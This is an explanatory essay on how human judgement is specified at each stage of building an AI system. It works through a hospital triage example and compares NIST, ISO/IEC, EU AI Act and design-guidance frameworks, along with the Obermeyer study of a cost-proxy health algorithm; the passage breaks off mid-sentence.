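# Human judgement in the AI development lifecycle: where it enters, who exercises it and how frameworks specify it

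## What counts as human judgement in building an AI system

In machine learning, a computer works out from examples how to turn an input into an output, so a programmer doesn't have to write the rules. The result is called a model. People choose what the model should predict, collect the examples, label each one with the correct answer, test the model on examples kept back from training, decide whether it did well enough, and put it to use. Laws and standards on AI generally require people to stay responsible for such systems. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk. But these texts often give little guidance on which decisions a team must make while building a system, or who should make them.

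Suppose a hospital receives messages from patients through its website faster than its nurses can read them. It builds a model that gives each message a score between 0 and 1 and sorts the messages into urgent and not urgent. A nurse reads the urgent ones straight away, while the others wait, perhaps until the next working day. The model is simple, but the hospital's team faces many of the same decisions as people building larger systems.

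### Judgement, rules and presence

Human judgement in building an AI system is a decision that a person makes when no stated rule or measurement settles the matter, and for which others can ask that person's reasons. Applying a rule does not count, and neither does being present without making the decision.

It is not always clear where rule-following ends and judgement begins. If the hospital's labelling guide makes every message about chest pain urgent, a nurse who marks "chest pain since this morning" as urgent is applying a rule. But if another patient writes that last year's chest pain has not come back, the nurse has to decide what the guide's author meant. Razeghi argues in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) that this problem is general. A principle may be too broad to settle a case, it may conflict with another principle, or the relevant facts may be unclear, and each time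 somebody has to exercise further judgement. Passi (2020) reports similar findings in *Data Vision*, based on fieldwork with people learning data analysis in two settings. He described the practice as "rule-based (rather than rule-bound)" because the same algorithm appeared sometimes as a mechanical sequence of steps and sometimes as a series of decisions that depended on the situation.

*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) describes a case similar to the hospital's. Chatbot developers often show an annotator, the person or model that does the labelling, two possible answers and ask which is better. In the paper's example, a user complains of tiredness and trouble concentrating, and the annotator is given three principles: be accurate about medical concerns, refer people to experts, and reduce the patient's anxiety. Candidate answers range from telling the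 user to see a doctor now, and listing a brain tumour as a possible cause, to assuring the user that they are healthy and need sleep. Annotators who rank the principles differently will prefer different answers, and each ranking is defensible, but the label does not record which ranking was used. Buyl and colleagues examined two datasets of this kind and found that annotators had a great deal of latitude and often used it arbitrarily. An arbitrary choice does not count as judgement, even when a human makes it.

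Measurement has a similar limit. *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, a 2026 paper on labelling, gives a method for splitting disagreement among annotators into parts that come from the item, the annotator, the occasion and the relations between them. According to the paper, the method makes the tension between consensus and plural views visible but does not resolve it. The hospital could learn that its nurses disagree mostly over vague messages, but it would still have to choose between following the majority and treating a single vote for "urgent" as enough.

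A person's presence is easier to verify than their judgement, which may be why people often accept presence as a substitute. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, describe someone who must click "approve" before any decision takes effect but who approves everything without thought, and so oversees nothing. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, write that putting a human into a decision cycle does not resolve who is accountable and may create new gaps in responsibility.

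### Human-centred AI, human-in-the-loop and human oversight

These terms often appear side by side as if they were interchangeable. Their literatures have different origins, and each addresses a different question.

Human-centred AI concerns the purpose of design. Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 scale of automation had ten levels, from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores the human. On that scale, more automation always means less human control. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) treats automation and human control as independent axes and proposes that designers usually aim for high levels of both. It allows exceptions, such as airbags, which must deploy without human approval, and piano playing, which people want to do themselves. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (Xu, 2026) describes the approach as a design philosophy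 under which developers build AI for and with people, to augment rather than replace them.

There is less agreement beyond that core. Pyae (2025), in *What is Human-Centeredness in Human-Centered AI?*, reviewed 81 definitions, found no consensus, and identified 26 attributes, which 120 practitioners rated on a seven-point scale. "Human values" had the highest mean rating, at 5.91. "Human control" averaged 5.38, with more varied ratings. Nearly all the attributes are qualities of a good system or needs of its users, such as trust, dignity and usability. User involvement and stakeholder engagement come nearest to a procedure, but neither is a specific decision with an assigned decision-maker and a threshold, so a team could accept all 26 attributes without knowing who should settle a disputed label.

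The phrase human-in-the-loop concerns where human input enters. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace it to three lineages. In aviation, the human in the loop is an operator who must prevent harm; in the debate on autonomous weapons, someone who authorises a consequential action; in machine learning, someone whose input helps to train the model. The machine-learning sense is broad. Yuen (2026), in *Advancing Cognitive Pairwise Comparisons for Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence and Data Science*, cites earlier work in which people select variables, training instances and models, set parameters, and assess and compare the results. Yuen objects that most methods for incorporating this expertise remain qualitative, and proposes converting a person's pairwise preferences into numerical weights. This makes the preferences explicit and repeatable,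 though a person must still hold and defend them. *Understanding How Humans Inject Knowledge into Machine Learning Workflows through Visual Analytics* (2026) notes of this literature that including a person in the pipeline does not make their participation effective.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity that reduces the risks of an AI system in use, in which one or more people monitor the system and step in when professional judgement, established criteria or the law require it. Baum and Laux use a causal test to distinguish a human in the loop, without whose contribution the process produces no output, from a human on the loop, who can stop or change a process that runs by default. They define an overseer as a person on the loop who is also systematically prepared and can monitor consciously and intervene so as to reduce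 risk substantially. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the division between in the loop and on the loop falls between level 5, where the computer acts if the human approves, and level 6, where the human has a limited time to object before it acts.

The meaning of "human-in-the-loop" has not settled. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a study of tutors who review conversations between students and an AI, adopts the distinction between gate and switch. Mitchell and colleagues, by contrast, treat human-in-the-loop as a common form of oversight, and Kandikatla and Radeljić assign it to running systems of medium or high risk. For a team building a system, the useful sense is the one from machine learning, in which people supply labels, corrections or approvals that the system or its training depends on.

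The difference matters in practice because the hospital could do well on all three counts without making its central decision, which is what "urgent" means. It could design the tool with patients and nurses, have nurses label ten thousand messages, and let a senior nurse pull any message out of the slow queue.

### Building the system and supervising it

Baum and Laux limit their taxonomy to run time, when a system is operating, and distinguish this from the developer's design choices. Much of the writing on oversight has the same focus, which is reasonable but leaves out decisions that the supervisor depends on.

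Suppose the hospital's supervisor notices every departure from the standard the hospital gave her. The labelling guide covers danger to life but omits patients who are about to run out of an essential medicine. In one week 1,000 messages arrive. By the guide, 100 are urgent, and the model finds 95 of them. Another 30 come from patients whose medicine is running out, and the model sends them all to the slow queue because it learned from labels that follow the guide. A weekly audit against the guide gives a detection rate of 95%. Counting those 30 messages as urgent would lower the rate to 73% (95 of 130). The supervisor applies the guide correctly but doesn't catch the 30 delayed messages, because the guide doesn't class them as urgent.

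Oversight also depends on earlier human judgements. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as comparing the system's behaviour with benchmarks such as "pre-defined performance thresholds", legal standards or professional norms, and someone has to define those thresholds beforehand. According to *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), a small set of decision-makers typically decides how a project collects and selects its data, and people need to agree at the start on the metrics and thresholds that would justify deployment. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026), a study of why teams abandon AI systems, lists undefined or unsuitable success criteria among the problems that earlier design decisions can cause during evaluation.

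A good nurse might see the problem if she read every message, including these 30, but then the hospital would have little use for the model. More realistically, she samples the slow queue, finds two or three such messages and reports them, and the team rewrites the guide and retrains the model. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight, which includes retraining and redesign. So building work can continue while the system is running. The nurse has reopened a decision from the building phase, and she can only do that well if she can find out what the decision was and who made it.

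*Humanwashing* (2026) argues that the metaphor of the loop fits learning, where human feedback changes the model, but fits deployed decision systems badly, because they apply what earlier training fixed. Mitchell and colleagues point out that tests before release cannot cover every action of an AI agent, a system that carries out many steps on its own, so somebody still has to assess its conduct as it runs. Judgements made while building the system determine what that person looks for.

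### The stages and the hospital's decisions

Writers on AI development disagree about how to divide the work into lifecycle stages. *AI lifecycle from a data-driven perspective* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed research papers, reports and legislation from 2020 to 2024 and found twenty lifecycle models with between 4 and 19 stages. Many stages had different names in different models, and some names had more than one meaning. "Model evaluation", for example, could mean comparing candidate models before deployment or assessing the whole project afterwards. The paper merged the twenty models into one with three phases and ten stages. The Alan Turing Institute's *What is the AI Project Lifecycle?* also uses three phases, design, development and deployment, and describes its model as a heuristic whose stages blend into one another.

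For following human decisions, a list of eight stages is enough:

1. Choosing the target, meaning what the system should predict or do.
2. Selecting the data.
3. Labelling the data and settling disagreements about labels.
4. Training, which includes the choice of model.
5. Testing.
6. Interpreting the test results.
7. Release.
8. Monitoring, with updates or withdrawal when needed.

Teams move back and forth between the ten stages that Wang and colleagues identified. Labelling and interpretation are not separate stages in that list, although both involve a good deal of judgement. Including labelling in "data preparation" makes it look like data cleaning.

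At the hospital, the team can measure a great many things and will still face six decisions that no measurement settles for it.

- What does "urgent" mean? Records can show which patients reached the emergency department within two days of writing. They cannot show whether a frightened patient with a harmless rash should wait until Monday.
- Whose messages should the model learn from? Last year's messages come from people who use the website. A count can reveal how few of them are over eighty, but not whether the project should stop until it has more.
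- Who labels the messages? Nurses, doctors and medical students differ in cost, speed and consistency. Comparing their accuracy requires a correct answer, which is what the team is trying to establish.
- What pass mark should the model reach? At one setting it might miss 5 urgent messages in 100 and raise 200 false alarms; at another, miss 2 and raise 500. The test supplies both pairs of numbers and no exchange rate between them.
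- What does a gap between groups of patients mean? If the model finds 95% of urgent messages from fluent English writers and 88% from others, the cause could be a small sample, poor labels or a real fault, and someone has to decide how much of a gap the hospital can accept while it finds out.
- Should the hospital release the model? A model can reach its pass mark in a month when too few nurses are on duty to answer the messages it flags.

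### Six questions for any specification

Razeghi observes that legal systems tolerate discretion as long as it is structured, reviewable and justified, and a judge's written opinion makes the review possible. The comparison with courts suggests asking whether a text that claims to govern decisions in AI development holds them to the same standard. AI development has few equivalents of the written opinion. Only two of the twenty lifecycle models that Wang and colleagues reviewed include details of documentation.

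Compare two instructions that the hospital might receive. One asks it to "ensure appropriate human involvement in labelling". The other has two nurses label each message separately from a written guide, sends any message on which they differ to a named doctor, requires that doctor to note a reason, stops the work for a revision of the guide if the nurses differ on more than one message in ten, and lets the patient safety committee reverse the doctor's ruling. The nurses could start work on Monday with the detailed version. With the vague one they would have to invent the procedure themselves, and nobody could later check whether they had followed it. Six questions bring out the difference:

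1. Which decision does the text cover?
2. Who decides?
3. On what evidence?
4. Against what threshold?
5. With what record?
6. Who can overturn the decision?

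## What the general frameworks say about each stage

A hospital looking for help with these six questions would probably start with a general framework, one written for almost any organisation and any kind of AI. The best known are a voluntary risk framework from the US government, a family of international standards, the EU's AI Act, and design guidance for product teams. These frameworks are most useful for deciding who should take part and what to write down. They mostly leave the hospital to make its own arrangements for thresholds and for the power to overturn a decision.

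### The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework divides risk management into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Governing means setting policies, assigning roles and holding people to them. Mapping means working out what a system is for, where it will run and whom it could harm. Measuring means assessing those risks, through tests and other methods, and managing means acting on them.

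NIST lists outcomes for an organisation to reach under each function. One outcome under Manage is a determination of whether the system achieves its purpose and whether its development or deployment should proceed. This is the hospital's release decision. The framework doesn't specify who makes it, and NIST chose not to prescribe how much risk an organisation should tolerate.

NIST's *Appendix A* matches groups of tasks to the kinds of people who carry them out. The design tasks include setting out a system's objectives and assumptions and gathering and cleaning the data. The appendix lists fourteen kinds of participant for these tasks, including data scientists, domain experts, members of affected communities, product managers and the system's funders. The hospital could check its team against this list and see, for example, that a group of data scientists and one doctor leaves out the patients.

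But the fourteen are listed in no order of precedence. If the funder wants to train on last year's messages and a patient representative objects that hardly any come from people over eighty, the appendix offers no way to settle the dispute. It also doesn't mention data labelling.

Testing runs through every stage, beginning with checks on the assumptions behind the design. Domain experts help the testing teams by interpreting outputs. At the hospital, a nurse might explain that a patient who wrote of "a tight band round me" was describing a possible heart attack, which the model missed. Someone else decides whether that miss should delay the release, but the appendix does not identify who.

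NIST adds that the people who verify and validate a system are ideally distinct from those who test and evaluate it. Verifying a system means checking it against its specification, and validating it means checking that it serves its intended use. Separating the jobs keeps the people who produce the results from also deciding whether they are good enough. But "ideally" is a weak word for such an important separation, because a hospital with a single data scientist could ignore the recommendation and still say that it follows the framework.

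Formal authority rests only with managers, senior leaders and the board. The appendix mentions processes for redress and response once a system is running, but it describes no way for a nurse's objection during testing to reach the board.

### Lifecycle processes in ISO/IEC 5338

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system life cycle processes* (2023), usually known by its number, 5338. It costs 181 Swiss francs, but India adopted the text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — AI System Life Cycle Processes* (2024), which anyone can read.

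The standard takes the processes of two older standards for systems and software engineering, adapts them to AI and adds three: knowledge acquisition, AI data engineering and continuous validation. An organisation that claims to conform must carry out every process, activity and task, or justify and document why one is not relevant.

In knowledge acquisition, a team decides what it needs to know about the field and how recent that knowledge must be. It then studies publications, analyses data, interviews or observes experts, and keeps a traceable record of what it learns. Before anyone wrote the labelling guide, the hospital's team could have used this process to ask nurses which messages cause harm if answered late, and might have heard about patients running out of medicine. The standard has no test for when a team has asked enough people.

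Data engineering includes labelling. According to ISO/IEC 5338, people who label data should be competent in the subject and trained on the labelling tool. Depending on the risk, their results "can be subject to review and correction". In ISO's drafting rules, "can" marks a possibility, "should" a recommendation and "shall" a requirement, so the hospital could have one nurse label each message, with no reviewer, and still comply with the standard. The standard doesn't specify how many annotators to use, what level of disagreement should stop the work, or who resolves disagreements. Its data quality provisions call for bias "within acceptable limits" but don't specify who decides what is acceptable.

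It is more concrete about the source of test data. It describes a model that seemed to recognise wolves but had learned to detect snow, because all the wolf pictures in its training data were taken in winter. Test data from a different source would have exposed the error. The hospital might therefore test on messages from another clinic.

Continuous validation starts once the system is running. The team watches for data drift, where the inputs depart from those the model learned from, and for concept drift, where the right output changes. For example, a new web form that cuts messages to 200 characters would cause data drift, while new medical advice on which symptoms need a same-day reply would cause concept drift. The team keeps a log and decides how often to check and whether to retrain. Retraining is due when deviations are "substantial". The standard is firmer about thresholds for systems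 that keep learning with no human interaction. It recommends defining thresholds for these systems and automatically returning to an earlier version when one is crossed.

Two other passages in ISO/IEC 5338 deal directly with decision rights. When an organisation sets requirements for a system's autonomy and puts a human in the loop, the standard calls for "a definition of which decisions the human can take", such as adjusting the thresholds that set the system's performance. This wording is almost identical to the second of the six questions, but the organisation has to supply the answer. Safety-related systems must also have an audit trail that covers data sources, risk analysis and decisions. It can include the reasons for key development choices, such as why the team preferred one model to another.

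The standard also lists decisions that AI brings into a project, such as retiring a system that no longer meets its requirements. One of them, updating the specification or the contract "to reflect the learned behaviour", deserves more care than it gets. An update can be justified if the model turns out to do something useful that nobody asked for. But if the hospital's specification requires the model to find 98% of urgent messages and it finds 95%, lowering the requirement to 95% would also reflect the learned behaviour. ISO/IEC 5338 recommends fixing the decision-making process in advance, and a note mentions "gates" at which an organisation's governing body can address key questions. The standard doesn't specify which changes must go through a gate.

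Actual pass marks appear only as examples. An annex describes a system that examines wind turbine blades for defects and selects regions for people to inspect. The system could go into use if, in a blind test, the selected regions contained at least 95% of the defects and made up no more than 20% of all regions. This pair of thresholds would suit the hospital well because it limits both the harm and the nurses' workload. With 1,000 messages, 100 of them urgent, the model would have to put at least 95 of the urgent messages in the fast queue and no more than 200 messages there in total. The annex does not record who chose the figures or why. It gives no examples of two later processes, moving a system into operation and validating it in use, because none were found in the collection of use cases it drew on.

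### Data quality and management systems

ISO and IEC have a separate series on data quality for machine learning. Part 4, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024), seems from its contents list to be the most detailed general text on labelling. It has headings for labelling specifications, participants' roles, task assignment, and checking and revising results. It also lists six roles in handling data, from planner to user. Only the scope and contents list of the published edition are public, so the headings show which topics it covers but not what it requires.

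A public extract from ISO/IEC's final draft of part 4 (2024) says that organisations should check data against specified targets, verify at each stage that they are on course to meet them, and protect the health and well-being of annotators. The process can result in approval to use the data in a project, a decision point that many frameworks lack, though the extract does not name the approver. The draft's abbreviations include "acceptance quality limit", a term from factory inspection for the worst average defect rate that a buyer will tolerate over a series of batches. This suggests that the full text treats labels somewhat like manufactured goods, with inspectors checking a sample of each batch. If so, someone still has to choose the limit, and at the hospital, mislabelling a message about chest pain is worse than mislabelling a request for a parking permit.

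Part 5, which ISO/IEC published under the same title in 2025, concerns accountability. Its public sample explains that a model's data may come from many outside parties, so when the model goes wrong it may be hard to establish whose data caused the error. To address this, the standard makes the governing body, such as a board of directors, accountable for data-quality strategy. The governing body delegates the strategy's implementation, and managers monitor data quality and answer to the governing body for the results. Only the headings of the text on their detailed responsibilities are public. This time the Bureau of Indian Standards' draft adoption (2025) does not provide the missing detail, because it leaves out the technical text and refers readers to ISO.

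The chain would help the hospital decide whom to blame for a bad dataset, but it would help less when two nurses disagree about a message, because the public text includes no one below the level of manager.

ISO/IEC 42001 is the best known of these standards, and organisations can seek certification against it. It too is free to read in its Indian edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024). It covers the management system, meaning the policies, roles, risk assessments and audits an organisation uses to run its AI work. Top management must assign responsibilities and authorities for relevant roles and communicate them. The organisation must set criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks and document how it assesses and treats risks.

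The standard is strongest on accepting risk. Before an organisation accepts the risk that remains after its safeguards, it must obtain approval from "the designated management". At the hospital, a data scientist could not decide alone that missing 5 urgent messages in 100 was tolerable. A designated manager would have to approve that against criteria the hospital had set. The standard therefore covers the decision, who makes it and the evidence, and it requires a record and a threshold, though the hospital chooses the threshold's value.

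ISO/IEC 42001 also has a list of controls that follow the lifecycle. They require an organisation to define requirements for data quality, specify criteria for verification and validation, and ensure that "appropriate requirements are met" before deployment. An organisation can leave out controls if it justifies each omission. One control calls for a way to report concerns. The accompanying guidance recommends qualified staff with powers to investigate and resolve a concern, a route to management, and protection from reprisals. A nurse who thought the labelling guide was dangerous could report it through this process. This is the closest any of the general standards comes to answering the sixth question, though a process for raising concerns is much weaker than a right to appeal against a particular decision.

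### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is law, and it distinguishes the provider, who develops a system or has it developed, from the deployer, who uses it. A hospital that builds and uses its own tool is both. The duties relevant here apply to high-risk systems. The hospital's model could qualify because Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes emergency healthcare patient triage, but whether sorting website messages counts as emergency triage is a matter of judgement.

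Four articles divide up the human work.

Article 10 covers data. The provider must have suitable practices for design choices, data collection, labelling and examining bias. It must also state its assumptions, in particular about what the data are supposed to measure. This last duty applies to the hospital's central problem. If the team uses emergency department visits as a stand-in for urgency, it has to say so, and a reader can then object that a patient without insulin may be in danger before she gets there. The data must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete, though the Act sets no numerical thresholds for these requirements.

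Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. For some uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it, with certain exceptions. The system's logs must identify those people. This rule specifies what is decided, who decides, how many must agree and what is recorded, but it applies to systems already in use. The Act has no equally exact rule for decisions made while building a system.

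Article 17 requires the provider to keep a written quality management system that includes procedures for testing and for data management, including labelling, and an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of management and other staff for all of these. The hospital must therefore write down who is responsible for labelling and for testing. It may choose almost anyone, and a lenient reader could accept a document that makes the head of IT responsible for everything.

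Article 26 requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The person on duty therefore needs authority over the running system, but the article gives her none over the labels or the pass mark that shaped it. If she reports that patients are running out of medicine, any revision of the guide depends on the arrangements the provider made under Article 17. Regulators can also order a provider to correct or withdraw a system that breaks the rules.

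None of these duties applies yet to high-risk systems. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the start date for most Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, National Law Review reports. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the same law widens the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. That could help the hospital investigate why its model misses more messages from some groups of patients than from others.

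The delay is directly connected to the Act's vague wording. The European Commission asked the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards that would turn the articles into technical requirements, including standards on dataset quality and human oversight. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it is legally presumed to comply. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* reported when negotiators reached their deal that the delay was meant to ensure the necessary standards were in place first.

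Some ISO texts have become European standards. Part 4 of the data-quality series is now EN ISO/IEC 5259-4 (2025), and the Slovenian Institute for Standardization issued a European edition of ISO/IEC 42001 in 2026. Both offer useful guidance, but adoption as a European standard does not by itself create a legal presumption of compliance.

### Human-centred design frameworks

Shneiderman's *Bridging the Gap Between Ethics and Practice* (2020) makes fifteen recommendations for teams, organisations and the industry. Teams should keep audit trails, follow sound engineering workflows, test for bias and build interfaces that explain the system's behaviour. Organisations should train staff, report failures and near misses, and set up internal review boards. Across the industry, regulators, auditors, insurers and professional bodies should provide independent oversight.

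These levels add people above the team who can disagree with it, whom a list of participants leaves out. An internal review board could reopen the hospital's definition of "urgent", and an outside auditor could report that nobody had justified it. Shneiderman describes what such bodies are for, but an organisation that sets one up still has to decide which matters must go before it and whether the team can release a system over its objection.

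Google's *People + AI Guidebook*, which its People + AI Research group first published in 2019, gives guidance at the level of the team. It advises designers to translate users' needs into data needs before they collect anything. It treats annotators, whom it calls raters, as users of a product, and advises designers to consider who is in the pool, what context and incentives the raters have, and whether the tool lets them change their minds. Much labelling guidance ignores these conditions, though they affect the labels. For example, a nurse who is paid per message and has no "unsure" button will give definite labels even when she has doubts.

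The *Guidebook* also recommends that teams weigh the consequences of false alarms against those of misses, which is the right way to approach the hospital's choice between 200 false alarms and 500. Its advice is for people who already have the power to decide. It doesn't assign that power, and it includes no procedure for a product team to use when a manager overrules the team on the pass mark.

### The six questions compared

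The table lists what each framework specifies for decisions made while building a system. It includes run-time rules where they are the closest equivalent. For the two data-quality standards, it covers only the public text.

| Framework | Which decision | Who decides | Evidence | Threshold | Record | Who can overturn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework and appendix | Tasks at every stage; whether to proceed | Many participants listed; leaders hold overall authority | Tests, with experts interpreting outputs | Left to the organisation | Objectives, assumptions, features of the dataset | Nobody named |
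| ISO/IEC 5338 | Requirements, data, labelling, testing, retraining, retirement | The organisation defines what the human may decide | Expert knowledge, test data, monitoring | Left to the organisation; examples only | Audit trail, compulsory for safety-related systems | Optional review of labels; "gates" for the governing body |
| ISO/IEC 5259-4 | Data quality, labelling, approval of data | Roles appear as headings | Measurements of data quality | Targets the organisation specifies | Measurement results, failure reports | Revision of labels appears as a heading |
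| ISO/IEC 5259-5 | Data-quality strategy and its execution | Governing body, then managers | Managers' monitoring | Left to the organisation | No specific record | Governing body oversees managers |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Acceptance of risk; controls across the lifecycle | Designated management, for remaining risk | Risk and impact assessments | The organisation's own risk criteria | Documented assessments and treatment | Staff who investigate concerns, in guidance |
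| EU AI Act | Data choices, testing, oversight in use | Staff named in the provider's accountability framework; deployer's assigned overseers | Examination of data, test results, outputs | General terms such as "sufficiently representative" | Written quality system, technical documents, logs | Overseers, for outputs; regulators, for the system |
| Shneiderman | Testing, review, outside audit | Teams, review boards, independent bodies | Audit trails, tests, reports of failures | None | Audit trails | Review boards and regulators, with powers left open |
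| *People + AI Guidebook* | Data needs, labelling, balance of errors | The product team | User research, raters' experience | The team weighs the costs of errors | Documentation of data | Nobody named |

The threshold column is the emptiest, but the gaps in the last column are probably more serious. A team can usually choose a threshold by talking to its nurses for an afternoon. Giving someone the power to reject that threshold is harder, because that person has to come from outside the team and the team has to accept the result.

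### Flexibility and its cost

The vagueness of general frameworks is partly deliberate, for good reasons. The introduction to ISO/IEC 42001 notes that organisations differ in their objectives, size and structure, that AI has many uses, and that governance has to be balanced against innovation. The standard therefore "avoids specific guidance on management processes". A rule that every model must find 95% of cases would be needlessly strict for a system that recommends films and too lax for one that detects heart attacks. Some organisations could not use two annotators and an arbitrator, because the standard's definition of an organisation includes a person working alone. Detailed rules also become outdated when new kinds of system appear between revisions of a standard.

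But in practice, each team makes for itself the choices that a framework leaves open. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that the new rules call for a person with competence, training and authority, but "Nobody says who exactly the person is." Her column is about people who supervise systems in use, where Article 26 at least requires that somebody be assigned. The complaint applies more strongly to the building stages. Two hospitals could adopt the same frameworks in good faith, yet a patient safety committee might define "urgent" in one, while in the other a new contractor might define it by choosing which column of the records to predict. Both hospitals could produce a policy, a list of roles and a risk assessment, and an outsider comparing these documents might not notice the difference.

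The argument for flexibility is convincing for values such as the hospital's pass mark, which no general text could set, but much less convincing for procedure. A general text could require that a named person outside the development team set the pass mark and record the reasons before anyone runs the final test, and that a named body be able to reverse the choice. Such a rule contains no number and would suit a bank as well as a hospital. The frameworks already contain parts of it. The AI Act requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds defined beforehand, its biometric rule requires two people, and ISO/IEC 42001 assigns risk acceptance to designated management.

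Small organisations would find this harder, and a three-person firm may have nobody outside the development team. It could ask a customer or a professional body to take the role, or record why it had not done so, which is the approach ISO/IEC 5338 already takes when an organisation leaves out a process. The burden would be modest compared with the cost of building the system.

More detail is feasible in texts with a narrower scope. China's standards for generative AI, the EU's Annex 22 on AI in drug manufacturing and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models each address a known kind of system, so they can be more specific about who does what at a particular stage.

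## Choosing the target and selecting the data

Before anyone labels an example or trains a model, a team decides what to predict, which data sources to admit, what to filter out, how much of each source to include in the mix, and what to document about these choices. Guidance on these choices is uneven. China has a national standard that sets a fixed percentage for rejecting a data source, but the general frameworks offer little on how to choose the target, although a mistake there can undo careful work at every later stage.

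### What to predict

A model can only learn to predict something that its data record. Often the data don't record what the team cares about, so the team picks a proxy variable, a recorded quantity that it expects to rise and fall with the unrecorded one. The hospital might use a visit to the emergency department within two days as a proxy for urgency.

A well-known example of a proxy going wrong comes from US healthcare. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined commercial software that health systems used to choose patients for programmes offering extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers applied such tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year. The software calculated a risk score from a year of each patient's insurance claims, without using race.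 In the health system studied, a score in the top 3% automatically put a patient forward for the programme, while a score above the 55th percentile prompted the patient's doctor to consider enrolling them.

The researchers had the software's inputs, its scores and the patients' later medical records, which outsiders rarely get. Their main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. At the cut-off score for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients at the same score. The researchers then simulated a version without this gap by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. In the simulation, the Black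 share of the automatically enrolled group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The cause was the software's target, which was how much a patient would cost in the following year. Health systems spent $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Barriers to reaching care and lower trust in doctors are among the likely reasons. The score predicted cost about equally well for both groups, so a team that tested the model against cost would have found almost nothing wrong. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059.

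Cost was a defensible target. The programme existed partly to save money, insurance claims record costs well, and an industry evaluation of ten such tools also judged them by how well they predicted cost. To see how much the choice mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way on the same data, changing only the target. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest.

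| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The models differ by less than five percentage points in the accuracy columns, and a team could reasonably defend choosing any of them. But the share of Black patients in the group nearly doubles from the top row to the bottom row.

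Doctors who reviewed the scores did little to correct the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made the figure 18.3%, a difference that chance could easily explain, while choosing those with the worst predicted health from the same score bands would have made it 26.9%. The doctors had the patients' records and the authority to decide, but they were working from a list ranked by a target that someone else had chosen.

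The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. In that dataset, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then changed only the model's target, replacing it with an index that combined health with cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

The new target is also a proxy. A chronic condition usually enters the record when a doctor diagnoses it, so a patient who seldom sees a doctor may look healthier than she is.

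The hospital could make the same mistake by using emergency visits to measure urgency. Suppose that 50 urgent messages come from patients who live nearby and 50 from patients who live an hour away and have no car. Of the nearby patients, 40 go to the emergency department within two days, but only 20 of the distant patients do. A model that predicted visits perfectly would flag those 60 messages and score 100% for both groups when tested against the hospital's records. But it would find only 80% of the nearby patients' urgent messages and 40% of the distant patients'. Later tests that rely on the same records could not reveal this difference.

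The duty to state assumptions under Article 10 of the EU AI Act would at least require this assumption to be written down. To test it, nurses could read a few hundred messages, including many that were not followed by a visit, and the team could compare their judgements with the records for each group of patients. The hospital should do this before training, while the target is still easy to change.

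### Which sources to admit

Generative models, which produce text, images or sound, learn from collections too large for anyone to read, so developers have to judge much of their data by source. China has unusually exact rules for doing so in State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard for generative AI services usually called GB/T 45654-2025. The standard, which took effect on 1 November 2025, includes a procedure for admitting training data, as well as rules for annotators and a test of the model's output.

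A source can be a web domain, a data supplier or an openly available dataset. Before collecting from a source, the provider must check a random sample, and may not collect from it if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". After collection, the provider samples again and may not train on a source that exceeds 5%. People, keyword searches or classification models can do the checking. Before training, the provider must still filter the data that passes.

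The provider must also put a specific person in charge of intellectual property and open a channel for complaints about it. Assessors interview this person to see whether they understand the job, which is a stricter test than most frameworks apply to a named role.

An appendix to GB/T 45654, which the standard offers as a reference method, describes how an assessor can check the provider's work:

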